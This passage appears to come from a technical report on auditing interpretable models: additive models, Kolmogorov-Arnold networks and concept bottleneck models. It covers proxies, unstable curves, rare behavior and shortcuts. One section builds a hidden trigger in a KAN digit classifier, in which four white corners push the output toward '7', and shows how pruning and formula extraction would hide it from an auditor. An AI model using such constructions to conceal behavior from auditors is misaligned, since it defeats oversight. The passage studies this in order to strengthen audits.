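Exact copies are the extreme case of concurvity, in which a curve in one feature is close to a sum of curves in the others. Pfeuffer, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling for Omitted Variable Bias in Deep Neural Networks*, prove a limit on the damage. Let ρ be the highest correlation between any function of one feature and any function of the rest. If the true relationship is additive, then

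squared error of the feature's curve ≤ squared error of the predictions / (1 − ρ²),

where the error of the predictions leaves out random noise in the outcome. With ρ = 0.9, the curve's squared error can be about 5 times that of the predictions, and with ρ = 0.99 about 50 times. Accurate predictions are therefore weak evidence for any single curve when features are closely related.

A developer can discourage cancellation during training. *Curve Your Enthusiasm* (Siems, Ripken and colleagues, 2023) penalizes the average absolute correlation between the outputs of each pair of curves. If all the outputs are uncorrelated, the variance of their sum equals the sum of their variances, so none of them can cancel on the training data.

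On California house prices, the penalty reduced this average correlation from about 0.2 to 0.05 and raised the typical prediction error from 0.59 to 0.66. Siems and colleagues also trained the model from 60 random starts with the penalty and 60 without. The curves for population and number of households largely canceled each other without the penalty and were nearly flat with it. The curve for median income, which is mostly unrelated to the other features, hardly changed.

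The penalty can't determine which of two related features should get the weight. For pairs such as longitude and latitude, some random starts put most of the weight on one feature, while other starts put most of it on the other. The penalty also applies only to linear correlation. In an example by Zhang and colleagues with two closely related features, a stronger penalty made the curves less correlated, but they still depended on each other nonlinearly.

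An average over pairs can also hide a serious case. A model with 20 features has 190 pairs, so if one pair cancels perfectly and the rest are uncorrelated, the average is only 1/190, or about 0.005. Even the largest pairwise correlation may look harmless. A curve that cancels the sum of 25 independent curves of equal variance has a correlation of only −0.2 with each of them.

### Features that stand in for others

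A curve can carry the effect of a variable that the model never received. Suppose an outcome depends on a feature x and an omitted variable Z, and their effects add up. Pfeuffer and colleagues prove that the best model without Z learns

f_X(x) + E[f_Z(Z) | x],

which is the true effect of x plus whatever x reveals about the effect of Z.

A credit model might be trained without ethnicity as an input, on past decisions in which belonging to one group added 2 to the score. If that group makes up 80% of applicants in region A and 20% in region B, and region itself had no effect, the curve for region will be 1.6 in A and 0.4 in B. A reader sees an unremarkable regional difference of 1.2, all of which comes from ethnicity. Like a leaking concept score, the curve contains information about something other than the variable it is named after.

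Removing the sensitive attribute from the inputs causes this problem. If the developer includes the attribute in training, the curve for region in this example becomes flat and the attribute's curve shows the step of 2. To make predictions without using anyone's ethnicity, the developer can then average the output over the attribute's distribution in the population.

Pfeuffer and colleagues tested this approach on brain scans from the UK Biobank, a large medical database, using a neural network in place of the curve to predict high alcohol consumption. They resampled the training data so that age was linked to the label, and tested on data without that link. The ordinary network's AUC was about 0.62, compared with about 0.70 after training on balanced data. Adding age as a separate term when refitting the last layer recovered most of the loss if they trained the rest of the network on different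 scans. Methods that remove the correlation with age after training recovered only a small part. The approach requires a record of the omitted variable, and it fails when the other inputs completely determine that variable.

### Equally accurate models with different curves

Chang and colleagues compared additive models that predict reoffending from the Broward County records behind the COMPAS dispute. Two of the models build their curves from small decision trees. The dense version updates each feature's curve in turn, so every feature can contribute, while the sparse version always updates the curve of the most useful feature next. The table gives their prediction loss (lower is better) and the number of people in each group.

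| Model | Everyone (6,172) | White (2,103) | Asian (31) | Native American (11) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 0.586 | 0.590 | 0.470 | 0.571 |
| Sparse | 0.589 | 0.590 | 0.500 | 0.558 |
| Dense, trained without race | 0.587 | 0.590 | 0.498 | 0.579 |

The dense model's curve for race shows a clear effect and the sparse model's is nearly flat, although the overall losses differ by about half a percent at most. An auditor who received only the sparse model might report that race plays no role, even though correlated features may have absorbed its effect. Two other additive models had similar accuracy, but risk rose strongly with time spent in custody in one and did not change with it in the other.

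Chang and colleagues conclude that sparse models can be unfair to rare groups and recommend dense tree-based models instead. The figures for the smallest groups are weak evidence because they cover only 31 and 11 people and point in opposite directions. The difference between the curves doesn't depend on those groups, but it doesn't establish which curve is right, because the dense model's race effect may itself be a proxy for something missing from the records.

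The same thing happens when the correct answer is known. Zhang and colleagues generated data in which the outcome depends directly on three features. One of these, X₅, is roughly the square of another feature, X₃. A neural additive model with the three correct features had a typical error of 0.528. Replacing X₅ with X₃ gave 0.539, a difference no larger than the variation between training runs. An auditor comparing the two models' accuracy couldn't tell which one used the real cause.

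Additive models don't always disagree. Di Cecco fitted the California house prices in four ways, including a neural additive model and boosted trees, and obtained similar curves wherever data were plentiful. The curves diverged mainly at extreme values. Siems and colleagues got unstable results on the same dataset, perhaps because they used different features. Theirs were district totals, such as the numbers of bedrooms and households, which rise and fall together, while Di Cecco used averages per household, which are less closely related. Di Cecco cautions that the curves may agree partly because the methods share a tendency to produce smooth ones.

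An auditor can try to describe all the good models instead of comparing a few. *Exploring and Interacting with the Set of Good Sparse Generalized Additive Models* (2023) approximates the set of nearly optimal models by an ellipsoid in the space of their coefficients. On FICO credit data, enlarging the ellipsoid by about 5% was enough to cover the true set. The auditor can then check whether any model in the set has a flat curve for a disputed feature. If one does, the data don't require that feature's effect. The models in such a set may also differ in how easy they are to audit. According to *Navigating the Rashomon Effect* (2025), some use few features with complicated curves and others use more features with simpler ones.

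### Auditing the curves

The first three steps below examine the finished model and need its code and training data. The last two also require retraining it.

1. Check in the code that each curve's network receives one feature, and run the four-point test on the deployed system from its original inputs. A feature such as "debt divided by income" already contains an interaction, which no curve will show separately.

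2. List the breakpoints of every curve over the whole range of values that the system accepts, which may be wider than the range in the training data. For each sudden jump, look up the training examples that fall on it. If there are none, the data can't justify the jump.

3. Try to predict each curve's output from the outputs of all the others. Where this works well, run the model on inputs that break the relationship, for example by setting one of two duplicate fields to zero.

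4. Try to predict each sensitive attribute from the model's inputs, then refit the model with the attribute included. A curve that changes substantially was probably carrying part of the attribute's effect. Report the error for each group along with the group's size.

5. Retrain from several random starts and with at least one other fitting method. If a curve changes and the accuracy doesn't, the audit should describe that curve as a property of this model and not as a fact about the population.

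### What pairwise terms add

Many additive models include terms for pairs of features to improve accuracy. Each of these terms is a surface, and a narrow spike is much easier to miss on a surface than on a curve. Twenty features have 190 possible pairs, and checking one surface at 101 values per feature requires evaluating it at 10,201 points.

The four-point identity no longer holds for a pair that has its own term. An auditor can still test for interactions among three features by choosing two values for each and running the model on all eight combinations. Adding the outputs with alternating signs gives zero if the model has nothing beyond pairwise terms.

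Surfaces also make the curves ambiguous in a new way. A developer can add any function of x₁ to its curve and subtract the same function from a surface that includes x₁. The predictions stay the same on every input, but an important curve can look flat. Curves and surfaces can be compared between models only if the models follow the same convention, such as requiring each surface to average zero along both of its axes.

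Proving that a decision is safe also gets harder. In a plain additive model, the worst-case total is the sum of the curves' worst cases. *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues, 2026) shows with a small example why this fails for surfaces. One surface contributes −2 when x₂ = 0 and 3 when x₂ = 1, while another contributes 3 when x₂ = 0 and −2 when x₂ = 1. Their sum is always 1, but an auditor who adds up the separate worst cases gets −4, because those worst cases require different values of x₂.

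Finding the smallest set of features that guarantees a decision is provably as hard for additive models with interactions of some fixed size as for unrestricted neural networks. Under standard assumptions, the search can take exponentially many calls to a verifier. For plain additive models, the number of calls grows only in proportion to the model's size.

An auditor can get around this by accepting the pessimistic sum, which is safe but may require more fixed features than necessary. Alternatively, the developer can restrict the interactions so that the features fall into small groups with no terms between groups, and the auditor can then treat each group like a single curve.

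Refaeli and colleagues tested both on nine datasets, using the pessimistic sum for models with all possible pairs and exact results for models with small groups. On COMPAS, an explanation had to fix an average of 51% of the features with all pairs and 20% with small groups. On HELOC, the figures were 38% and 21%. Part of the difference comes from the pessimistic method. The models with small groups were at least as accurate on seven of the nine datasets, so a developer can often make the audit easier without losing accuracy.

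## Reading a Kolmogorov-Arnold network

Every function a Kolmogorov-Arnold network learns has a single input, so each can be plotted as a curve rather than a surface. Features interact only because the network stacks these functions in layers. An auditor can therefore examine every function exactly and still not know what the functions do together.

### The curve on one edge

In the original design by Liu and colleagues, each edge computes

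φ(x) = w_b · silu(x) + w_s · Σᵢ cᵢBᵢ(x).

The first term is a fixed smooth curve, silu(x) = x / (1 + e⁻ˣ), multiplied by a learned weight. The second is the spline, which also has a learned weight. Each Bᵢ is a bump that is nonzero only over a few neighboring grid intervals, and training adjusts its height cᵢ. A cubic spline on a grid of five intervals has eight bumps, so ten numbers (eight heights and two weights) determine the curve.

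An auditor can check such a curve interval by interval. Within each interval, the spline is a single cubic polynomial, so its highest and lowest values lie at the ends or where its slope is zero. The silu term is known and smooth, so software can bound what it adds. This check will catch any narrow jump that a sampled plot could miss.

The check should continue past the ends of the grid. A few intervals further out, all the bumps are zero and only the silu term remains. During training, the grid moves to follow the values that reach each edge. But an unusual combination of ordinary inputs can push a sum inside the network beyond its range on the training data, to a part of the next curve that was not fitted to any example.

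### What the representation theorem means for an audit

By the Kolmogorov-Arnold theorem, any continuous function of n inputs, each between 0 and 1, has the form

f(x₁, …, xₙ) = Σ_q Φ_q(Σ_p φ_{q,p}(x_p)),

where each φ and Φ is a continuous function of one variable, p runs from 1 to n, and q runs from 1 to 2n + 1. This is a KAN with two layers. For two inputs, it has ten inner curves and five outer ones.

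If a model is additive, an auditor knows that its features don't interact. The KAN form gives no such guarantee, because any continuous function can be written this way, including one with a hidden trigger. Only the limits on a particular network's size, depth and smoothness restrict what it can do.

KANs whose curves are made of straight-line pieces can reproduce ReLU networks exactly on a bounded domain, according to a proof cited in *Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (Ni, Guo and colleagues, 2026). A layer of straight lines computes the weighted sums, and a curve that is flat and then rises applies the ReLU. Every plot in such a KAN would be a straight line or a line with one bend, yet the network would be as hard to understand as the ReLU network it copies.

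Limiting a KAN's size excludes some functions. Ni and colleagues prove that the number of spline coefficients needed to approximate every smooth function to a fixed small error grows at least exponentially with the number of inputs. They also trained networks on 60,000 images of handwritten digits with random labels, which a network can only memorize. With up to 500,000 parameters, an ordinary network learned all the labels, while KANs learned 19.4%, compared with 10% for guessing. When trained on the correct labels, the ordinary network classified 98.6% of test images correctly and the KANs 97.3%. It may therefore be harder to train a KAN to store arbitrary exceptions. But the KANs still learned over 5,000 more labels than guessing would get right, and a planted trigger requires storing only one exception.

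### How stacking brings interactions back

A KAN can multiply two inputs although its nodes only add. The identity

2xy = (x + y)² − x² − y²

shows how. In a network with two inputs, two middle nodes and one output, the first middle node receives x and y through straight lines and holds x + y. The second receives them through parabolas and holds x² + y². The output is half the square of the first minus half of the second, which equals xy.

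The six plots show three straight lines and three parabolas, and none shows a product. Suppose x is 1 when a certain mark is present and 0 otherwise. Then y affects the output only when the mark is present, but the two curves that start at y would suggest y always matters.

Adding the exact limits of each part doesn't give exact limits for the output, as with pairwise terms in an additive model. If x and y lie between 0 and 1, the first term ranges from 0 to 2 and the second from −1 to 0. Adding the extremes gives a range of −1 to 2, but xy ranges only from 0 to 1.

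Stacking can also make a jump much narrower than it looks in any single plot. Suppose an input between 0 and 1 passes through three curves in a row. The first two are 0 up to 0.45, rise in a straight line to 1 at 0.55, and stay there. The third is zero except for a bump between 0.45 and 0.55. The changing part of each curve takes up a tenth of the axis, but the network's output is nonzero only for inputs between 0.4995 and 0.5005, a thousandth of the range.

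### From a trained network to a formula

Liu and colleagues proposed shrinking a KAN until a person can write it as a formula. Their example is exp(sin(πx) + y²), which they fit with a network that has five middle nodes and 15 edges.

1. Sparsify. Training adds two penalties to the prediction error. One is the average size of each edge's output over the data, summed over all edges. The other is an entropy that is low when a few edges account for most of that sum.

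2. Prune. The software keeps a middle node only if its largest incoming edge and its largest outgoing edge both have an average size above 0.01. In the example, one node and three edges survive.

3. Plot. The software draws edges with small outputs more faintly. The user sees what looks like a sine, a parabola and an exponential.

4. Replace the curves. The user chooses a function f for each edge, and the software fits c · f(ax + b) + d to sampled values of the curve. After more training, the constants settle at 1.0 · exp(1.0y² + 1.0 sin(3.14x)), which is the true formula.

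In 2024, Liu and colleagues presented KANs as more accurate than ordinary networks on small scientific problems, and as "collaborators" that could help people rediscover laws of mathematics and physics. They also argued that extracting a formula from a KAN in stages was more robust than searching for one directly, since the user can inspect and correct each stage. Ni and colleagues later found that KANs had a strong accuracy advantage when each nonlinear part of the target function used one input, but that this advantage often shrank sharply when a part combined several.

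*Are Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks (KANs) Suitable for Imbalanced Data Classification?* (2025) argues for auditing the curves directly. It describes each curve as "readable as a univariate function without approximation or attribution", so a biologist can compare a protein classifier's curves with what is known about proteins. In one case, a curve showed why a model had failed, when the performance score showed only the failure. This kind of audit works best when a feature has a single curve that leads directly to the output.

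### A network with 50,816 curves

Even a modest digit classifier is hard to read in full. With 784 pixels, 64 middle nodes and 10 outputs, a KAN has 784 × 64 + 64 × 10 = 50,816 edge functions. Alter, Lapid and Sipper (2024), in *On the Robustness of Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks*, trained one with 508,160 parameters, or ten per edge. Each pixel has 64 curves, and the horizontal axis of every second-layer plot is a sum of 784 first-layer curves. If each of the 64 sums can fall into any of five intervals, there are up to 5⁶⁴, or about 5 × 10⁴⁴, combinations of polynomial pieces. Many can't occur, but an auditor can't quickly tell which.

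A trigger can be built from five of these 50,816 edges. Suppose white pixels have the value 1 and black pixels 0, and one middle node receives only the four corner pixels, each through a straight line of slope 1. Its sum reaches 4 only when all four corners are white. The edge from this node to the output for "7" can be a cubic spline with five intervals between 0 and 4 that is exactly zero up to 3.2 and then climbs to 10. Four white corners then add 10 to the score for "7".

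The reading procedure would delete the node that detects the trigger. Suppose all four corners are white in one image out of 10,000 and black in the rest. The average output is then 0.0001 on each incoming edge and 0.001 on the outgoing one, both far below the pruning threshold of 0.01. Replacing the curve with a formula would also lose the trigger if none of the sampled images had white corners, because every sampled value would be zero.

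An auditor who prunes a copy of the network may therefore read a simple and accurate model that lacks the behavior the audit is looking for. Unless the developer deploys the pruned network, the auditor also has to check the original. One useful check compares each curve's maximum over its whole range with its average over the data. Here the outgoing edge has a maximum of 10 and an average of 0.001, which should prompt a closer look.

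Pruning can also damage a finished network. *Watermarking Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks for Emerging Networked Applications via Activation Perturbation* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports that pruning 10% of a digit-classifying KAN cut its accuracy from 96.7% to 29.1%, while an ordinary network lost no accuracy. Alves and Vicente removed the least active 20% to 25% of the edges in their small language model with almost no loss. They ranked whole edges by activity, which probably explains much of the difference.

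### Why the formulas are unstable

The last step of the procedure is fragile even without a trigger. *In-Context Symbolic Regression for Robustness-Improved Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (Sovrano, Losavio and colleagues, 2026) gives two reasons. First, different functions can fit the same curve almost equally well. Between −1 and 1, sin x and x − x³/6 differ by less than 0.01, but at x = 3 they are 0.14 and −1.5. A different random start or a slightly different grid can change which one the software picks. Second, the usual method fits each edge separately, so it ignores how later curves affect a small error.

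Sovrano and colleagues instead test each candidate inside the full network. They replace one edge with the candidate, retrain briefly, record the network's error, and undo the change. After trying all the candidates, they keep the best one and move on to the next edge.

The researchers compared methods on ten physics formulas while varying the number of nodes, the strength of the sparsity penalty and the number of pruning rounds. The best alternative to the usual method reduced the median test error by 99.8% in the best case, from 9.49 to 0.021, and by 13.6% in the worst. Testing candidates in the full network gave the lowest median error on seven formulas. On the other three, fitting edges separately worked best once they replaced the splines with another type of curve.

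These figures measure prediction error, and Sovrano and colleagues judged the agreement between formulas only by inspection. The experiment is therefore weaker evidence that their method finds the same formula each time, or the right one. The method also takes a lot of compute. With 25 candidate functions on each edge and 100 training steps for each function, the digit classifier with 50,816 edges would need 127 million steps.

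Whether a curve has a simple formula may also depend more on the grid than on what the network learned. Alves and Vicente tried to fit the 50 most active edges in each layer of their language model with six simple functions. With two grid intervals per curve, 93% to 97% of the edges had a nearly perfect fit. With five intervals the share fell to 18.7%, and with ten to 13.3%, although the models predicted text about equally well. On the coarsest grid, every curve in a layer is a mixture of the same six shapes, so a simple formula will fit most of them.

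### Training smaller networks

A developer can make a KAN easier to audit by training it to be small. In *Optimized Architectures for Kolmogorov–Arnold Networks*, Bagrow and Bongard (2026) multiply each edge function by a gate that is either open or closed by the end of training, and they penalize open gates. They also make the network's depth learnable, for instance by placing a possible output after each layer. Because the gates close during training, an auditor can read the same small network that the developer deploys.

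On concrete-strength data, their network had a typical error of 4.87 megapascals with 64 edges, compared with 4.91 for an ordinary KAN with 351 edges. On the Ikeda map, a chaotic system, a network with 16 edges did as well as one with 48. The savings depended on making the network's depth learnable, since gates alone made predictions worse on all ten of their benchmark formulas. On a simulated ecosystem, the smaller networks were less accurate, sometimes much less.

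Even a small, accurate KAN can have misleading curves. When Bagrow and Bongard trained an ordinary KAN on sin(x + y²), it fitted the data fairly well, but none of its curves resembled any part of the formula. When they added gates, curves in the first layer resembled x and y², but the sine was still spread over two later layers. A network may therefore square y even if an auditor sees no parabola among its curves.

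### Information planted in the curves

Lu and colleagues hid a watermark in a KAN's edge functions so that the model's owner could recognize a stolen copy. They alternated ordinary training with updates that pulled the first layer's outputs toward a chosen pattern. They then trained a separate network to distinguish the marked model's outputs from those of an unmarked one.

The detector recognized the mark on 100% of test images, and the marked model classified 96.23% of the digits correctly, compared with 96.68% for an unmarked KAN in a separate test. The mark was also hard to remove. After 60% of the model was pruned and the model was retrained, the detector still recognized the mark on 93.7% of digit images, but on only about half of the images in a clothing dataset.

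Edge functions can therefore hold deliberately embedded information with little loss of accuracy. A watermark doesn't make the model decide differently when a trigger appears, so it is not hidden behavior. Lu and colleagues didn't test whether a person would notice the watermark in the plotted curves.

Alter and colleagues tested a different weakness by searching for small pixel changes that make a KAN misclassify an image. Small and medium KANs, including the one with 50,816 edges, were less robust to the strongest of these attacks than ordinary networks of similar size. Large KANs were more robust. The attacks exploit accidental sensitivities left by training, and the results for the smaller networks show that making a network's curves visible doesn't prevent these sensitivities.

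Nobody appears to have published a test in which one team plants a trigger in a KAN and another tries to find it. The case that KANs can hide behavior therefore rests mostly on structural arguments from the representation theorem, the exact rewriting of ordinary networks, and constructions like the four white corners. This evidence is weaker than the evidence for concept models, where researchers have measured leakage in many trained networks and observed what happens when someone corrects the scores.

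### KANs at the scale of language models

Researchers have not shown that KANs work at the scale of large language models. *Singularity Formation* (2026) calls its KAN examples relatively small and leaves large-scale tasks to future work. Barez and colleagues write that KANs take more resources to train than ordinary networks and still lack a convincing demonstration at that scale.

Alves and Vicente came closest with a variant of 286 million parameters, which still performed worse than an ordinary network. It also shares its learned functions among groups of connections rather than giving each edge its own curve. In their comparison of models with about 14 million parameters, the KAN variants and ordinary networks all scored between 62.4% and 63.1% on the main grammar test, so a developer would gain no clear accuracy by switching to a KAN.

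## What a passed audit can still miss

Suppose a model's leakage scores are close to zero, corrections raise its accuracy, and its concepts respond to the right parts of the image. These results are averages over the inputs the auditor tried. The model may still behave differently on inputs that are too rare to affect the averages, or on kinds of input the auditor didn't test.

### Rare behavior and leakage scores

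Suppose two models have scores S and S′ that differ on only a fraction ε of inputs, where the second model may do anything. How much can this difference change the information the scores carry about a label Y with |Y| classes?

Let B be 1 on the inputs where the scores differ and 0 elsewhere. Its entropy is h(ε) = −ε log₂ ε − (1 − ε) log₂(1 − ε). The limit follows in three steps:

1. Learning B as well as S′ can't reduce what one knows about the label, and B itself supplies at most h(ε) bits. Therefore I(S′; Y) ≤ h(ε) + I(S′; Y | B).
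2. Where B is 0, the two sets of scores are identical. Where B is 1, S′ can reveal at most log₂|Y| bits. Therefore I(S′; Y | B) ≤ I(S; Y | B) + ε log₂|Y|.
3. Knowing B can add at most h(ε) bits to what S reveals. Therefore I(S; Y | B) ≤ I(S; Y) + h(ε).

Together, these give

I(S′; Y) ≤ I(S; Y) + 2h(ε) + ε log₂|Y|,

and swapping S and S′ gives the same limit in the other direction. With ε = 0.0001 and 200 equally common classes, the information can change by at most 0.0037 bits, or 0.0005 of the label's entropy. Alhejji and Smith (2019), in *A Tight Uniform Continuity Bound for Equivocation*, prove a sharper limit, h(ε) + ε log₂(|Y| − 1), which is 0.0022 bits here. Their limit applies to the uncertainty that remains about the label, so it also covers conditional mutual information.

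A change this small is easy to overlook. If a model's concepts-task leakage score (CTL) is 0.05, adding a behavior that affects one input in 10,000 changes the score by at most 0.0005 in this example. With two equally common labels, the simpler limit is 0.003. The change could also be smaller than the estimation error. If an estimate averages a quantity that varies between images with a standard deviation of 1 bit, 10,000 images give a standard error of 0.01 bits.

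The rarity of a hidden behavior does not limit its effect on the people concerned. If the behavior reverses one decision in 10,000, a hospital network that reads a million x-rays a year would get about 100 reversed decisions annually.

A test set may not contain any of these inputs. If they make up a fraction ε = 1/10,000 of all inputs, the probability that n random inputs include none is (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is 61% for 5,000 inputs and 37% for 10,000. An auditor needs about 30,000 to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one. If 10,000 inputs show no instance of a behavior, the auditor can conclude with 95% confidence only that it affects at most about 3 inputs in 10,000. This assumes that the test inputs resemble those in deployment and that the auditor would recognize the behavior, but one more error could go unnoticed in a bird classifier that already gets a fifth of its images wrong.

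### A head with 1,024 cases

A hard bottleneck allows a stronger check on part of the model. With ten yes-or-no concepts, the head can receive only 2¹⁰ = 1,024 inputs. An auditor can list the label for each one, and a radiologist could review the whole list in under three hours at ten seconds per entry. This check covers rare combinations as thoroughly as common ones. It also proves that anything in an x-ray can affect the label only by changing one of the ten answers.

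The table doesn't show whether the answers are true. Suppose the encoder reports a bone spur whenever an x-ray carries a particular marking. The head then returns the grade that the radiologist approved for patients with bone spurs, which is wrong for a patient who has none. If the marking appears on one x-ray in 10,000, that concept's accuracy falls by at most 0.01 percentage points.

The hard bottleneck makes such behavior easier to catch in an individual case. With soft scores, the marking could change the label while every concept still rounded to the correct answer. The encoder has to change an answer when the scores are hard, so a radiologist who compares the answers with the x-ray can notice the mistake. This doesn't help if nobody makes the comparison, or if the x-ray is so unclear that either answer seems reasonable.

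Each additional concept doubles the number of cases. Twenty concepts give about a million, and the 112 bird concepts give about 5 × 10³³. If the head is linear, the auditor can use its weights instead of listing every case. The largest possible lead of one label over another is the difference between their baselines plus the sum of the positive differences between their weights.

Ordinary encoder mistakes can add up even when a model combines its concepts by the right rule. Skirzyński and colleagues built a task in which a model checks Sudoku boards using 27 concepts, one for each row, column and block. A board is valid only if every row, column and block is valid. If an encoder gets each concept wrong 1% of the time, independently, it makes at least one mistake on 24% of boards. At a 3% error rate, it does so on 56%. When they reduced the image resolution from 50 to 10 pixels per cell, each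 concept became only a few points less accurate, but the share of boards with at least one wrong concept rose from a quarter to more than half.

Someone may also plant a rare behavior on purpose. Baniecki and Biecek report planting triggers in prototype networks. *Guarding the Gate* (Lai, Yang and colleagues, 2024) reports the same for concept models and proposes a defense, but the defense is guaranteed only against triggers up to a certain size. There are proofs that planted behavior can be undetectable, but they concern far less restricted networks than the ones discussed here.

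### Shortcuts

A model can also learn to depend on the wrong evidence without anyone intending it to. A shortcut is a pattern that predicts the label in the training data for a reason that doesn't hold elsewhere. *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* describes a model that discovered its own concepts in dash-camera images. Background features dominated those concepts, and the model ignored red lights and stop lights. If the test images come from the same source as the training images, the shortcut works on them too, so high accuracy may reassure the auditor.

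In *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining*, Enouen and Galhotra (2025) study what happens after a person finds a shortcut. They use the prototype network PIP-Net and a concept model that scores images against text descriptions. An expert reviews the learned concepts and removes the unwanted ones, such as the background in a bird classifier. This can fail because the remaining concepts still carry some of the background information, or because the model relied on the background so heavily that it performs badly without it.

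They therefore retrain the model, using the scores of the removed concepts to estimate how strongly the shortcut appears in each training image. They give more weight to images that break the pattern. If 90 of 100 waterbirds appear on water and 90 of 100 landbirds on land, waterbirds on water make up 45% of the data. They would make up 25% if species and background were unrelated, so each gets a weight of 0.25 / 0.45 ≈ 0.56. Waterbirds on land make up only 5%, so each gets a weight of 0.25 / 0.05 = 5. The method also alters images that fit the pattern, for example by adding a picture of bamboo to a waterbird on water. Worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the group where the model is least accurate, improved by up to 26% over the original model.

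The repair depends on the expert recognizing the shortcut in the concept list. Enouen and Galhotra point out that shortcuts are more explicit in models that discover their own concepts, while an ordinary CBM may hide them among its other concepts. For example, a list of 112 bird attributes has no entry for "water in the background". A model that uses the water has to encode it in the score for another attribute, such as a wing or a bill, so the expert won't find a water concept to remove.

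### Corrections on unfamiliar inputs

Interventions can work well in an audit and fail when conditions change. Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning*, corrected concepts on images to which they had added random black and white specks. An expert could still recognize most of the concepts. On CIFAR-10, the noise lowered a CEM's accuracy from 80.1% to 32.9% before any corrections. After they corrected every concept, the results were:

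| Model | Clean images | Noisy images |
|---|---|---|
| CEM | 90.6% | 75.3% |
| Ordinary CBM | 89.3% | 89.3% |

An auditor who tested only clean images would prefer the CEM. But its corrected vectors still come from the image, so noise in the image reaches the head even when every displayed concept is right. The researchers call this leakage poisoning. The ordinary CBM's two figures match because a full correction replaces everything its head receives, so the match isn't evidence that its encoder can handle noise.

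Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues propose a minimum standard that an auditor could adopt. After someone corrects a set of concepts, the model should be at least as accurate as the best classifier that knows only those concepts' true values. If it is less accurate, the information it takes from the image hurts its accuracy more than it helps.

Their own model, MixCEM, gives each concept a fixed vector and adds a second vector computed from the image. It multiplies the second vector by 1 − H(p̂), where p̂ is the predicted probability of the concept and H is its entropy in bits. At p̂ = 0.5 the second vector disappears, at 0.9 about 53% of it remains, and at 0.99 about 92%. This helps because encoders tend to be less certain about unfamiliar images. But if an unfamiliar image produces a confident score, almost all of its extra information still gets through.

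MixCEM usually met the standard on noisy images, though not on CIFAR-10. It didn't make the encoder robust. On the CUB bird dataset with a quarter of the concepts, adding noise to 5% of pixels reduced MixCEM's accuracy before corrections from 74.5% to 29.7%, and the CEM's from 74.4% to 24.1%.

The researchers also used TravelingBirds, a version of CUB in which the background predicts the species during training but not in the final test. When the concept list was incomplete and every concept was corrected, MixCEM was over ten percentage points more accurate than a CEM variant designed to respond well to corrections. The researchers suggest that the fixed vectors help because they can't carry information about the background. In his later defense of leakage, Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that it can make corrections fail when conditions change.

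New kinds of object cause a different failure. Skirzyński and colleagues trained models on six of the ten foot shapes in their cartoon robot benchmark and tested them on all ten. For a robot with an unfamiliar foot, the correct answer to every foot concept is "no", so the head gets no information about whether the foot is pointed or flat. With every concept corrected, the CBM classified 77% of these robots correctly, compared with 92% of the others. When the list instead contained a general concept for foot shape, the figures were 91% and 93%. Checking each answer would not reveal this problem, since every answer is true.

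An auditor who trains a probe only on familiar inputs may also underestimate what a model's vectors contain. A probe trained on robots with unfamiliar feet recovered the shape of those feet from the CEM's vectors with 99% accuracy, but probes trained on robots with familiar feet were between 30% and 90% accurate on the unfamiliar ones.

The result of a correction test also depends on who makes the corrections. Skirzyński and colleagues compared a simulated expert with a language model, each of which answered about 80% of the concept questions correctly. The expert's corrections gave the CBM 42% of the improvement that perfect corrections would have given, while the language model's gave only 11%. The expert's mistakes were spread evenly over the concepts, but the language model did no better than chance on whether a robot has knees, the concept that most often needed correcting. An audit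 that simulates users whose mistakes are spread evenly could overestimate how much real users will help.

### What an auditor can check completely

The table separates what an auditor can establish for every possible input from findings that depend on which inputs the auditor tried. The last column lists questions that no test on the available data can settle.

| Architecture | Completely | Only by sampling | Not from the available data |
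|---|---|---|---|
| Concept bottleneck model | The head, if it is linear or has few hard inputs | Whether scores follow their concepts; leakage; the effect of corrections | What the encoder does with kinds of input missing from the data |
| Prototype network | The weights that turn similarities into a label | Why patches match; whether people see the same similarity | Which patches match in kinds of image missing from the data |
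| Neural additive model | Every curve over its whole range | How features vary together; how stable the curves are when retrained | The effects of variables that nobody recorded |
| Kolmogorov-Arnold network | Every edge function; all outputs only if the network is small enough | The combined behavior of a large network | The effects of variables that nobody recorded |

The encoder is the main obstacle in the first two rows. A color image of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 values, each with 256 possible levels, so the number of possible images has more than 360,000 digits. An auditor can test only a tiny share of them, and most are meaningless noise. High accuracy doesn't rule out hidden behavior either, since a bird classifier can be almost as accurate when its prototypes are pictures of cars. The useful tests therefore add a new kind of input, such as images from another hospital or camera.

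In an additive model, rare behavior is little harder to find than common behavior, because a list of breakpoints shows a jump that affects one applicant in 10,000 as clearly as one that affects half of them. An auditor still needs new data to find out whether two curves that cancel each other will stop doing so.

A KAN can be closer to either group, depending on its size. For a network with 16 edges, an auditor may be able to prove limits on the output over the whole range of inputs. For one with 50,816 edges, the auditor can still check every curve but will probably have to sample their combined effect. The sample can miss a rare combination, just as it can miss a rare image.

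The complete checks also don't cover how the model's inputs were produced. If one feature of an additive model is a "bone spur score" from a separate image network, the feature's curve shows exactly how the score affects the result. The auditor still has to test the image network to learn what the score means, as with the encoder of a CBM.
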